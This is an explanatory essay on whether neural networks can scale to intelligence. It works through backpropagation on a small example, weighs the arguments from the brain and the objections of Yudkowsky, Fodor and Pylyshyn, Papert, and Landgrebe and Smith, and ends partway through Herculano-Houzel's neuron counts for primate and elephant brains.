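# Whether neural networks can scale to intelligence: the concept and its current implementations

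## What the claim says and what the terms mean

A neural network is a system of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and adjusting the weights changes its behaviour. Connectionism is the view that neural networks can explain intelligence or provide a way to build it. The best-known argument for it is that the brain is a network of neurons and is intelligent, so a large enough artificial network should in principle be intelligent too. Critics focus on the networks people actually build. In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester, argues that these networks are unmanageable from a software engineering standpoint because nobody can develop them piece by piece, repair a fault without risking new ones, or explain their behaviour from their components.

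Much of the dispute arises because the argument from the brain is about a concept, any learning network of simple units, while Boiten's complaint is about an implementation, a particular design with its architecture, training rule and data. A defect in one implementation counts against the concept only if every feasible design would share it. Boiten does not claim this; he would "love to see compositional approaches to neural networks", though he expects them to be hard. Intelligence here has roughly its everyday meaning, the ability to reason, use language, plan and cope with unfamiliar problems across many subjects.

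### A network small enough to work by hand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* divides the units of a typical network into input units, which receive information, output units, which hold the result, and hidden units in between. Each unit has an activation, which is a number. The network computes a unit's activation by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adding up the products, and passing the sum through a fixed rule (the activation function), such as replacing negative sums with zero.

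Suppose a network has to tell horses from fish. This example is simplified from one in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. One input unit stands for "has hooves" and another for "swims". Each feeds two hidden units, A and B, which feed a single output unit that should read 1 for a horse and 0 for a fish. The network's six weights start at arbitrary values. For a horse, the inputs are 1 and 0. With the starting weights in the table below, A is 0.5, B is 0.2, and the output is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.2, which is 0.8 too low.

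Gradient descent means repeatedly changing each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For a weight leading into the output unit, the change is

learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the sending unit.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from A to the output rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. The weights leading into A and B are harder to adjust because A and B have no specified target values. Backpropagation solves this by passing the error backwards along the connections. A's share of the error is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and B's is 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The same formula, with these shares in place of the output error, gives the changes to the weights leading into A and B.

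| Connection | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| hooves to A | 0.5 | +0.048 | 0.548 |
| hooves to B | 0.2 | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| swims to A | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| swims to B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A to output | 0.6 | +0.040 | 0.640 |
| B to output | −0.5 | +0.016 | −0.484 |

After this one step, the network's output for the same horse is about 0.27 instead of 0.20. The two "swims" weights did not change because that input was zero. Training repeats the step over many examples until the errors are small, and nobody writes a rule about horses into the network.

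### How developers make a current language model

A language model works on the same principle at a much larger scale. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers). It uses an architecture called the transformer, in which each position in a text can draw on information from the others. In a model that predicts text, such as GPT-3, each position draws only on earlier ones. A mechanism called attention calculates how much each of those positions contributes.

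In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous quantities of text. The right answer is the token that actually comes next, so this stage needs no human labelling. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced a rewarded output. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check that a mathematical answer is correct or that code runs. Many recent models also learn through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering.

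After training, the weights usually stop changing. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains that updating them needs training infrastructure, risks the loss of earlier skills, and requires new evaluation and safety testing every time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that do update their own weights, attributes most of the burden to this repeated testing. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and external approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model in use once its weights change. Providers do issue updates, but centrally and at intervals of weeks to months rather than after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). The mathematics of the horse-and-fish network would allow further training at any time, so keeping weights fixed is partly a choice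 about cost and certification.

### Three claims that sound like one

"Neural networks can scale to intelligence" can mean at least three things. The representation claim is that some neural network of feasible size, with the right weights, would be intelligent. The stronger learning claim is that a feasible training process can find such weights. The scaling claim, the strongest of the three, is that present designs will become intelligent with more parameters, data and computation, without a new idea.

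Ciphers show how the representation claim can hold for a task while the learning claim fails. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that simple threshold units can compute "and", "or" and "not", and that larger networks of them can carry out complex logical calculations. Decryption with a known key is such a calculation, so a network with the key built into its weights could do it perfectly. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible method, including training a network, can work out how to decrypt it from sample messages.

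Experiments on multiplication show the difference between the learning claim and the scaling claim. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. A two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when the training examples at first included the intermediate sums. The researchers removed some of these steps at each pass through the data until only the question and the answer remained. When they trained on questions and answers alone from the start, accuracy stayed below 1%, and a twelve-layer network trained the same way did no better.

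The network had trouble with the middle digits of the product. If digits are numbered from the right, starting at zero, then because of carrying, digit *k* of the product depends on every pair of digits, one from each number, whose positions add up to *k* or less. Under ordinary training the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later a fourth. It then stalled on the remaining four in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. When Bai and colleagues added a second training target, the running sum at each digit, the network learned the task without training on worked steps. For the scaling claim, this target counts as a new idea, though a small one designed for a single task. Twelve layers is also a modest test of size. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters levelled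 off at 95%, far above 1% but still short of mastery.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes a "strong" hypothesis that once researchers have a scalable architecture, simply training ever larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour. The "weak" hypothesis, which Gwern ascribed to DeepMind at the time, is that researchers still have to invent the right algorithms module by module, although each module can then grow. Someone with the weak view accepts the representation and learning claims but rejects the scaling claim.

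Gwern explains why predicting text might lead to intelligence. A predictor learns the easy regularities first, such as letter frequencies, spelling and which words occur together, and removing the errors that remain requires understanding. Predicting "she" correctly in a sentence about a woman called Janelle reduces the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice if the word were wrong. A model that predicted as well as a person would have to handle causes, motives and arguments. Gwern admits that this reasoning alone had never convinced him, and the three claims help explain why. It describes what a very good predictor would be able to do, but doesn't establish whether any feasible amount of training would produce one.

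The boundary of the scaling claim is also unclear. Since early 2025, a growing share of the improvement in language models has come from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Whether this counts as scaling the "present design" or as a new idea depends on how specifically one defines that design.

### Two senses of "incremental"

A system is incremental if it can take in new knowledge, or a new or repaired part, without retraining the whole system or losing what it already had. Taking in knowledge and taking in parts are separate abilities, and a system can have one without the other.

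One is learning over time. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes it as learning from new data or tasks while retaining earlier knowledge and adapting as the world changes. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. The other is the engineering ability Boiten has in mind. It depends on compositionality, which means that people can understand a whole from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. When a system has this property, engineers can build and test its parts separately, reuse them, and replace a faulty one. In Boiten's view current networks lack it, so retraining a network to fix one fault affects more than that fault and may introduce others that are hard to discover.

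Ordinary accounting software is incremental in the engineering sense, since a programmer can swap out the tax module, but it doesn't learn from use. An adult can learn Portuguese, but no surgeon can transfer that knowledge to another person. Anyone who says that intelligence must be incremental therefore needs to say whether they mean that it must learn from experience or that its parts must be swappable, because people, the one undisputed example of general intelligence, have only the first ability.

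Most agents built on language models (systems that carry out tasks with tools) run on frozen weights, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes, but a developer can attach a store of written notes. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such a store, tested this on 97 simulated banking requests, with four attempts at each. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule for later use. When the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate with the model Mistral Large was 1.6 times that of an agent that could search the bank's policy documents but kept no notes. When it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the ratio was 2.6. The benchmark's feedback was always correct, which most workplaces could not guarantee. This is a borderline case because the system as a whole learns over time while the network inside it does not, so whether it answers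 the critics depends on whether they were objecting to the network or to the whole product.

### Three senses of "analysable"

A system is analysable if people can work out how it produces its outputs and predict what it will do. Researchers pursue this in three ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

Tracing a mechanism means finding the steps inside the network that lead from input to output. Bai and colleagues did this, in part, for their successful multiplier. Its first layer forms products of pairs of digits and stores them at various positions in the text, and its second layer retrieves the ones needed for the next digit of the answer. To check that the network used the right information, they changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. They also read an approximate running sum from the network's internal activations. This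 counts against Boiten's statement that current systems have "no internal structure that relates meaningfully to their functionality" if it is meant to cover all networks, but a two-layer network that does one arithmetic task is far from the systems he was writing about.

Researchers can predict a system's behaviour without knowing how it works. GPT-3's average error was close to the value extrapolated from smaller models, but Gwern knew of nobody who had made a quantitative forecast of which abilities would come with that error. Predicting abilities matters more to an engineer, and Boiten points out that it is especially hard when the same input can yield different outputs, because one correct answer shows only that the system is capable of producing it.

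A mathematical theory would establish in general what networks of a given kind can do and what they will learn from training. Frank Rosenblatt proved one such result for the earliest trainable networks. If some set of weights gets every example right, his training rule will eventually find such a set. For modern networks, even basic questions are still debated, such as why very large networks do well on new data when they could memorise their training data instead.

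None of this settles whether a network could be intelligent. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, summarized a 2008 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that real progress requires truly understanding what one is trying to make. A reader of the post replied that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning does so routinely. The reply is fair as a point about capability, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to trust the result. A critic may grant all three claims about intelligence and still object to the opacity.

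### What "current implementation" has meant

Rosenblatt's perceptrons of the late 1950s had a single set of adjustable weights connecting inputs directly to outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons cannot compute certain simple functions. Networks with hidden layers can compute them, but Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone could train such networks. Funding and interest declined for over a decade. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the backpropagation rule, and "the current implementation" came to mean a small network trained for one job. NETtalk, from 1987, turned written English into speech sounds. Another network, by Rumelhart and James McClelland, learned the past tenses of 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training, during which it made childlike errors such as "broked".

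After 2012, faster processors, large public datasets and better architectures let networks with many layers outperform rival methods, and the phrase came to refer to them. By 2020 it could mean GPT-3, a single network that could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after reading a few examples in its input. Developers have since added heavy reinforcement learning. Some objections lapsed when the design that prompted them changed. For example, Minsky and Papert's doubt about training hidden layers lapsed in 1986. Other objections still apply after several changes of design. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how, in simple networks trained by a rule from 1949, learning one association often disrupts those already learned. Tablan and colleagues give the same problem as one reason for not changing the weights of a 2026 language model.

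## The argument from the brain and the objections to it

The argument from the brain has five steps.

1. Brains are networks of simple units, and experience changes the connections between the units.
2. Brains are intelligent.
3. So at least one network of simple, adjustable units is intelligent.
4. Artificial neural networks share the features of brains that make them intelligent.
5. So a large enough artificial neural network will be intelligent.

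Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and almost nobody denies it. But it establishes only that an intelligent network exists. It leaves open which features of the brain matter, how anyone could find the right connections, and whether today's networks lack anything besides size. Step 4 depends on the answers to all three questions, yet people who use the argument usually assume step 4 rather than argue for it.

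Even so, the brain is a more useful example than a proof on paper. Gwern notes that theorists have several algorithms that would solve AI in principle but need computers bigger than the universe. Because a brain fits inside a skull, steps 1 to 3 support the representation claim, that some network of feasible size would be intelligent, as long as replacing biological units doesn't take impossibly many artificial ones. The steps give weaker support to the learning claim. People learn a great deal in a lifetime, but they start with a brain that evolution shaped, while an untrained network starts with arbitrary weights. The steps don't support the scaling claim because they don't concern present designs.

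### Moravec's version: computing power

An early version of the argument was about computing power and made no case for artificial neural networks. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) begins with the evolution of intelligence in animals. Vertebrates and molluscs descend from a common ancestor with only a primitive nerve net, yet both branches produced animals that solve problems. Moravec describes a filmed octopus that found a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probed the bowl, went back to its lair several times, then gripped the bowl and the cork and pulled. Birds, using brain regions that mammals lack, do well on learning tests. Moravec concludes that since intelligence evolved more than once, it may be easier to construct than people assume.

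Several independent examples of intelligence make it more likely that intelligence depends on something these animals have in common, rather than on some peculiarity of primate brains. But they all have neurons, bodies and a long evolutionary history, so the comparison cannot show which of these an engineer has to reproduce.

Moravec then estimated how far computers fell short. The human eye handles about ten images a second, and he reckoned that the visual cortex applies about a thousand simple operations to each, such as detecting edges, or 10,000 operations a second on images of a million points. The PDP-10, a computer that AI laboratories used at the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. His estimate for the whole brain showed a similar gap. Forty billion neurons, each switching on or off up to a thousand times a second, give 40 trillion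 bits a second, against at most 10 million for the computer.

Moravec compared the situation to flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but even clever aircraft designs struggled without a light, powerful engine, and designs were easier to refine once something flew. He expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent computing power within about ten years. To use it, he proposed running programs written in ordinary programming languages, Lisp and Algol, on many linked processors. He therefore used the brain to estimate how much computation intelligence needs, without copying its design. This avoids step 4, but assumes instead that programmers will work out what to do with the computing power.

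*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) questioned this seventeen days later. The file name includes the initials JMC, probably those of the computer scientist John McCarthy. The comments said that the ideas of the time might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and that existing computers might already be fast enough with the right programs. They also said it was fallacious to argue for neural nets because animals have them, since animal minds evolved and evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer could.

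The comments also argue that if speed is all that is missing, a slow computer should be able to do the job slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would take about 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to fully process one image, so he should have been able to demonstrate a solution to vision. This is a good test of a program that already exists, but it works less well for a method that depends on training. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, by a figure Gwern gives. At a million operations a second, roughly the PDP-10's speed, it would have taken about ten billion years. Nobody in 1976 could have found out by experiment whether such a method worked, which supports Moravec's complaint that the shortage of computing power was distorting research.

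But his date was wrong. According to New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), which quotes a recent essay by the computer vision researcher Samuel Albanie, Moravec published a new estimate 22 years later. He put human-level thought at about 100 trillion instructions a second, roughly a hundred times his 1976 figure, and expected affordable machines to reach it by the 2020s. Because his estimate changed so much, it is a weak guide to when to expect results.

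Albanie came to agree with Moravec in 2021, when a simple system trained with far more computation beat the vision architectures he had spent months designing. The blog's author replies that computing power is necessary but not sufficient, because language models are a limited architecture. Albanie's experience supports scaling, at least in vision, but this evidence comes from an experiment with artificial networks and does not depend on any comparison with brains.

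### Gwern's and Sutskever's versions: networks that resemble brains

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, that ever larger networks of a scalable design will show more sophisticated behaviour, relies on two claims about the brain. He expects a suitable architecture to apply much the same machinery everywhere, as he believes the brain does. He also thinks a stronger network is largely a scaled-up version of a weaker one, just as he thinks the human brain is largely a scaled-up version of other primates' brains. Both claims about the brain could be false even if steps 1 to 3 are true.

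Gwern came to accept the hypothesis because of results that came in after 2010, not because of the brain. When he first met its advocates in 2004, their calculations struck him as numerology, since no general algorithm existed that could use extra computing power. He also lists ways that predicting text could have failed to produce intelligence. Training might have required more text than exists, or impossibly large networks. Abstraction might have needed a different architecture, or the network might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason. The existence of intelligent brains does not rule out any of these failures.

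Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more exact version of the argument at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that a ten-layer artificial network should be able to do any cognitive task that a brain can do in a tenth of a second. The reasoning is that neurons are slow, so a signal can pass through only a few of them in sequence in that time. If one layer of artificial units can do what the brain does in one of those steps, a network needs only as many layers as there are steps.

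Ten layers in a tenth of a second means one step every hundredth of a second. Moravec assumed that neurons can change state every thousandth of a second, which would allow a hundred steps in the same time. This difference matters little because developers can add layers. The assumption that one artificial neuron is equivalent to one biological neuron matters more, and the forum post's author finds it extremely dubious. If imitating one real neuron takes several layers of artificial ones, the required depth grows by the same factor. The argument would then require a larger network but could still hold, unless real neurons do something that no reasonable number of artificial units can imitate.

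Even with that assumption, Sutskever's argument supports only the representation claim. It implies that suitable weights exist, since one could in principle copy them from a person's brain, but it doesn't show that training would find them. It also covers only what people do in a tenth of a second. In the same talk, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he associated that speed with intuition and treated reasoning as a further ability that makes a system less predictable.

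Sutskever made a broader argument in his speech at the University of Toronto, which Shimabukuro (2025) dates to 6 June 2025. "The brain is a biological computer," he said, and he asked why a digital computer could not do the same things. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* comments that he relied on intuition more than on technical detail. Sutskever's argument here doesn't depend on neural networks. Someone who expected intelligence to come from hand-written rules could accept it, so it gives no reason to prefer connectionism.

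### Yudkowsky's objection: resemblance proves little

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked step 4 in 2008, arguing that two things that share one property need not share another. An alchemist who gives lead a yellow glaze makes it resemble gold only in colour. Earthworms also have neurons, so a network of neurons is not enough for human intelligence, and in his view artificial units barely resemble biological neurons. By contrast, a computer chip adds correctly because its designers understood addition and arranged the transistors to perform it, regardless of whether the chip looks like an abacus. Someone who expects a network to be intelligent, he said, should likewise be able to explain how, without mentioning the brain.

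Yudkowsky also questioned whether the brain's abilities come from its neurons. Evolution cannot easily replace a basic material once the rest of the body depends on it, so animals may think with neurons only because neurons were what they had. Their intelligence may come instead from the long process of selection that shaped the design. In that case, an engineer who copies the neurons leaves out the process that made them work. One answer is that training also repeatedly adjusts a design according to its results. Whether training can achieve what selection did in animals is an empirical question that the resemblance between networks and brains does not settle.

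Yudkowsky made an exception for a network as similar to a human brain as two human brains are to each other. One reader pointed out that simulations of the retina and the auditory cortex had given the expected results, and inferred that a detailed enough simulation of a whole brain would be intelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that such a project would eventually succeed if researchers were willing to run and correct flawed copies, although he expected other approaches to compete with it. Both sides therefore accepted that a network similar enough to the brain would be intelligent, but they disagreed about how similar it had to be.

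The economist Robin Hanson replied that a few failed analogies are little reason to distrust analogy. He wrote that one person may see only a surface similarity where another, who understands abstractions the first does not, sees a similarity of causal structure. For neural networks, this would mean that brains and artificial networks are intelligent for the same reason, perhaps because both store what they learn in a vast number of adjustable connections. Hanson's reply shows how step 4 could be true, but proving it would require identifying the shared cause and testing it.

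After large language models appeared, readers argued over whether Yudkowsky had been wrong or had only made a limited point. His critics quoted other remarks from the same period, including that he was "no fan of neurons" and that neural networks had gone thirty years without producing real AI. They added that people had been right to draw optimism from the brain. His defenders answered that he had denied only that resemblance to the brain guarantees intelligence. One of them argued that a network was never sufficient by itself and that the task of predicting text mattered as well, because GPT-4's network would not have become competent across many subjects if its developers had trained it only to play chess.

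The defenders are right about the logic, as the earthworm example shows. But language models count against Yudkowsky's view that progress requires understanding what one is trying to build. Their developers had no account of what intelligence is, yet the systems now do many things that most people in 2008 would have said required intelligence. The analogy is a weak argument, but someone who gave it some weight in 2008 would have made better forecasts than someone who gave it none.

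Resemblance to the brain may also explain less of the progress than optimists supposed. At a panel held by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), one speaker recalled believing for fifty years that making an AI system a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but said they no longer really believed this. If the speaker is right, step 4 requires only a rough likeness to the brain, and engineers gain little by refining it.

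### Whether "network" describes only the material

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different objection in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this feature of thought systematicity and attributed it to a symbolic architecture, in which thoughts have parts, as sentences have words, and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. Neurons could run such a system as transistors run a word processor. Calling the brain a network would then describe only its material, and the symbolic system it runs would explain intelligence.

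Connectionists therefore had to either explain systematicity without a symbolic system or accept that their networks add only details about how the brain implements one. The objection weakens step 4, because artificial networks might share the brain's material but lack its architecture. It weakens step 5 less, because Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking what explains human thought. A trained network that came to run a symbolic system would still be a neural network, and might well be intelligent.

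Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, answered that a network can represent structure without storing separate symbols. His method assigns a list of numbers to each person in a thought and to each role, such as the one who loves. It multiplies every number for a person by every number for that person's role, then adds the resulting tables together.

For example, let John be (2, 1) and Mary (1, 3), and let the lover's role be (1, 1) and the loved one's role (1, −1). Multiplying each person by each number in their role gives (2, 1) and (2, 1) for John as lover, and (1, 3) and (−1, −3) for Mary as loved one. Adding these produces four unit activations for "John loves Mary": 3, 4, 1 and −2. "Mary loves John" gives 3, 4, −1 and 2. Every unit helps to represent both people, but later units can recover the lover by adding the first pair of activations to the second and halving the result. This gives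 (2, 1), or John, for "John loves Mary" and (1, 3), or Mary, for "Mary loves John". Network units already compute weighted sums like these.

Smolensky thought symbolic rules approximately describe what such a network does, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. His construction shows that networks can have structured thoughts without a conventional symbol system underneath. A critic can still object that nothing forces a network to learn such a scheme, so its systematicity would depend on the details of training, whereas people seem to develop it reliably. Only tests on trained networks can show how often they acquire systematicity.

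Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, thought that connectionists and believers in symbolic rules were both mistaken in looking for one mechanism behind all thought. He denied that having one brain is a reason to expect one. He compared them to someone who hopes to explain a tiger's stripes by studying how life began. Tigers did come from the first living things, but the chemistry of those beginnings does not explain what a tiger looks like. Similarly, the fact that neurons take part in both chess and falling in love does not explain either of them or show that the two work alike.

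Papert preferred to ask which tasks are easy or hard for a given network to learn. His example was a small network that took 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle to learn to detect whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, were different. The task combines two simpler ones, detecting 1 followed by 0 and detecting 0 followed by 1, and either would have been much easier to learn alone. In their book on perceptrons, Papert and Minsky had also proved that in certain situations a combined task can be harder than its parts by an arbitrarily large factor. Papert therefore warned that connectionists were building on toy problems and had no analysis to show that their methods would work at a realistic size.

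The proof applied to very simple networks, and Papert argued that connectionists had to show that newer networks avoided the problem. They never produced a general proof, but networks such as GPT-3 later learned many tasks in a single set of weights, so combining tasks is not always impractical. His point about explanation has held up better, since knowing GPT-3's architecture and size is not enough to predict which tasks it will fail. But a builder does not need one mechanism for everything, because the same training rule can produce different mechanisms for different tasks within one network.

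### Landgrebe and Smith: whether anyone could obtain the model

Sutskever's remark about biological computers resembles a more formal idea in physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. If the brain is such a system, then a computer can in principle do whatever the brain does. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, agree that the brain is entirely physical but conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

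They note that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, but their main reply is that a simulation would need the equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and for the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with the brain. Nobody has such a model or could take the measurements. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats Deutsch's principle as a plan for building something. Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that no adequate model can ever be obtained by any method, including training. They grant that the universal approximation theorems give networks enough capacity, so in effect they accept the representation claim and reject the learning claim.

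Their formal argument rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic for a given quantity if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, the factor is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But over many rounds, a single player has about as many wins as losses, and one of each multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is equivalent to a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%. The table shows the results for players who start with $100.

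| Rounds | Average over all players | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players pull the average up while nearly everyone else is ruined, so someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what would happen to a particular player.

Landgrebe and Smith see the same danger in machine learning. Low training error predicts later performance only if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of cases turn up as often as they did in training. They argue that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later cases will always come from a different distribution, and good results in training don't guarantee good performance on them.

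The gamble shows a gap in this reasoning. It is non-ergodic, yet its rule fits in one sentence and anyone can calculate both columns of the table from it. A network trained on the histories of thousands of players could also be applied to new players from exactly the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack its recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on the absence of those patterns, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not establish. Language clearly has some recurrent patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models produce mostly correct syntax. They describe these models as partial but do not derive a limit on how far a partial model can improve.

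The lack of a guarantee also does not make success impossible. A network may do well on unfamiliar cases even though no theorem guarantees it, just as a doctor trained in one city may do well in another.

A person also learns from a limited past and then acts in a world that keeps changing, with no guarantee that the past was a fair sample. If that ruled out learning, it would rule out human learning too. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one physical system can do this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings. To keep their conclusion, they need to show that the brain has some means of coping that no artificial system could have, and their general argument about complex systems doesn't identify one.

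Landgrebe and Smith might answer that engineers, unlike evolution, have to model the brain first. But nobody gave GPT-3 a model of the brain, and its weights came from predicting text. Landgrebe and Smith count the result as a huge implicit model, and they doubt that any sample could adequately represent what human intelligence produces. But an intelligent machine only has to reason well about unfamiliar problems, which requires a far less complete sample than reproducing one person's every response. They also argue that intelligence needs the whole system, because drugs and partial damage impair the brain. This shows that a brain depends on its parts, but a machine built differently might not need the same ones.

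Their last reply to the argument from physics is that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of events and would not predict an open environment. The same is true of a living person's brain, yet people are intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with fresh, withheld material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false, since most long paragraphs that people type into a language model have never appeared before and the model often answers them sensibly. They presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty, but they would have to specify how deep before a success could count against their prediction. They do concede that flawed or contaminated benchmarks don't show that machine intelligence is impossible.

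## What neuroscience shows about size, common structure and innate wiring

Gwern believes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up version of other primates' brains, with much the same machinery throughout. Anatomists can check both claims. If they are right, human intelligence evolved through the enlargement of an existing design, which is a precedent for step 5 of the argument from the brain. If human intelligence instead depends on wiring that evolution shaped for particular jobs, the brain mainly shows what a very long search over designs can produce.

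### How Herculano-Houzel counted neurons

For decades, textbooks stated that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. In 2007 the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists where these numbers came from, and none could name a source. Herculano-Houzel knew of no direct estimate for a whole human brain before 2009 (*The Human Brain in Numbers*, 2009).

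Herculano-Houzel's method, the isotropic fractionator, turns the brain into what she called soup when she spoke to Muehlhauser (2014), in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*. A detergent dissolves the tissue, leaving the cell nuclei in a known volume of liquid. Every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so researchers can shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, count those in small samples under a microscope, and calculate the total. To find the share that are neurons, they add a marker called NeuN, which labels the nuclei of neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* lists a few kinds of neuron that the marker misses but treats their numbers as negligible. Processing a human-sized brain takes about a month. The method gives reliable totals but destroys all the wiring, so it can test only claims about the number of cells.

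Herculano-Houzel found that the relation between brain mass and number of neurons differs among mammalian groups. In rodents, brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates the power is 1.056, and the brain is only about 11 times as heavy. Rodent neurons get bigger on average as their number rises, whereas primate neurons stay roughly the same size. The capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while the capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52-gram brain.

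She worked out the primate rule without human data and then used it to predict the figures for a human brain. The table compares the predictions for a 1.5 kg brain with the human count and a later count for an elephant. She calculated each predicted figure separately, so the parts do not add up exactly to the totals.

| Brain | Mass | All neurons | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
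| Predicted by the rodent rule | 1.5 kg | 12 billion | 2 billion | 10 billion |
| Predicted by the primate rule | 1.5 kg | 93 billion | 25 billion | 61 billion |
| Human, counted | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion | 69 billion |
| African elephant, counted | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 251 billion |

The human brain has within 8% of the number of neurons predicted for a primate brain of its size, and about seven times the number predicted for a rodent brain of that size. Herculano-Houzel concluded that it is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain", which has a remarkable number of neurons but packs them as other primate brains do.

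The total number of neurons in the human brain fits the primate prediction better than the numbers in its main parts do. The human cortex, the folded outer layer responsible for much of perception and thought, has about a third fewer neurons than predicted, and a surplus in the cerebellum nearly makes up the difference. In 2009, Herculano-Houzel called the human cortex slightly below expectation. In her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), which draws on more primate species, she judged that both parts fit the primate rules. The human count is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the available studies and put the possible range at 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion is five times the rodent prediction, so the contrast between rodents and primates holds, but the range is too wide to support a claim that the human count matches the primate prediction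 to within a few per cent.

### The elephant

Elephant brains are about three times as heavy as ours, which was a problem for explaining human intelligence by brain size. Herculano-Houzel expected to resolve it by finding that elephants have fewer neurons than humans. In 2009 she suggested that elephant brains probably follow something like the rodent rule, which would give them about 23 billion neurons.

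In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) then counted the neurons in the brain of one adult male elephant. They cut the right half into 381 pieces, processed each separately, and doubled the results. The total was 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure and eleven times the estimate from the rodent rule. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to some kinds of thought. This elephant had 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while most mammals have about four. The researchers speculate that the extra neurons control the trunk, which has no bones or joints and a very sensitive tip. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human cortex but only a third as many neurons.

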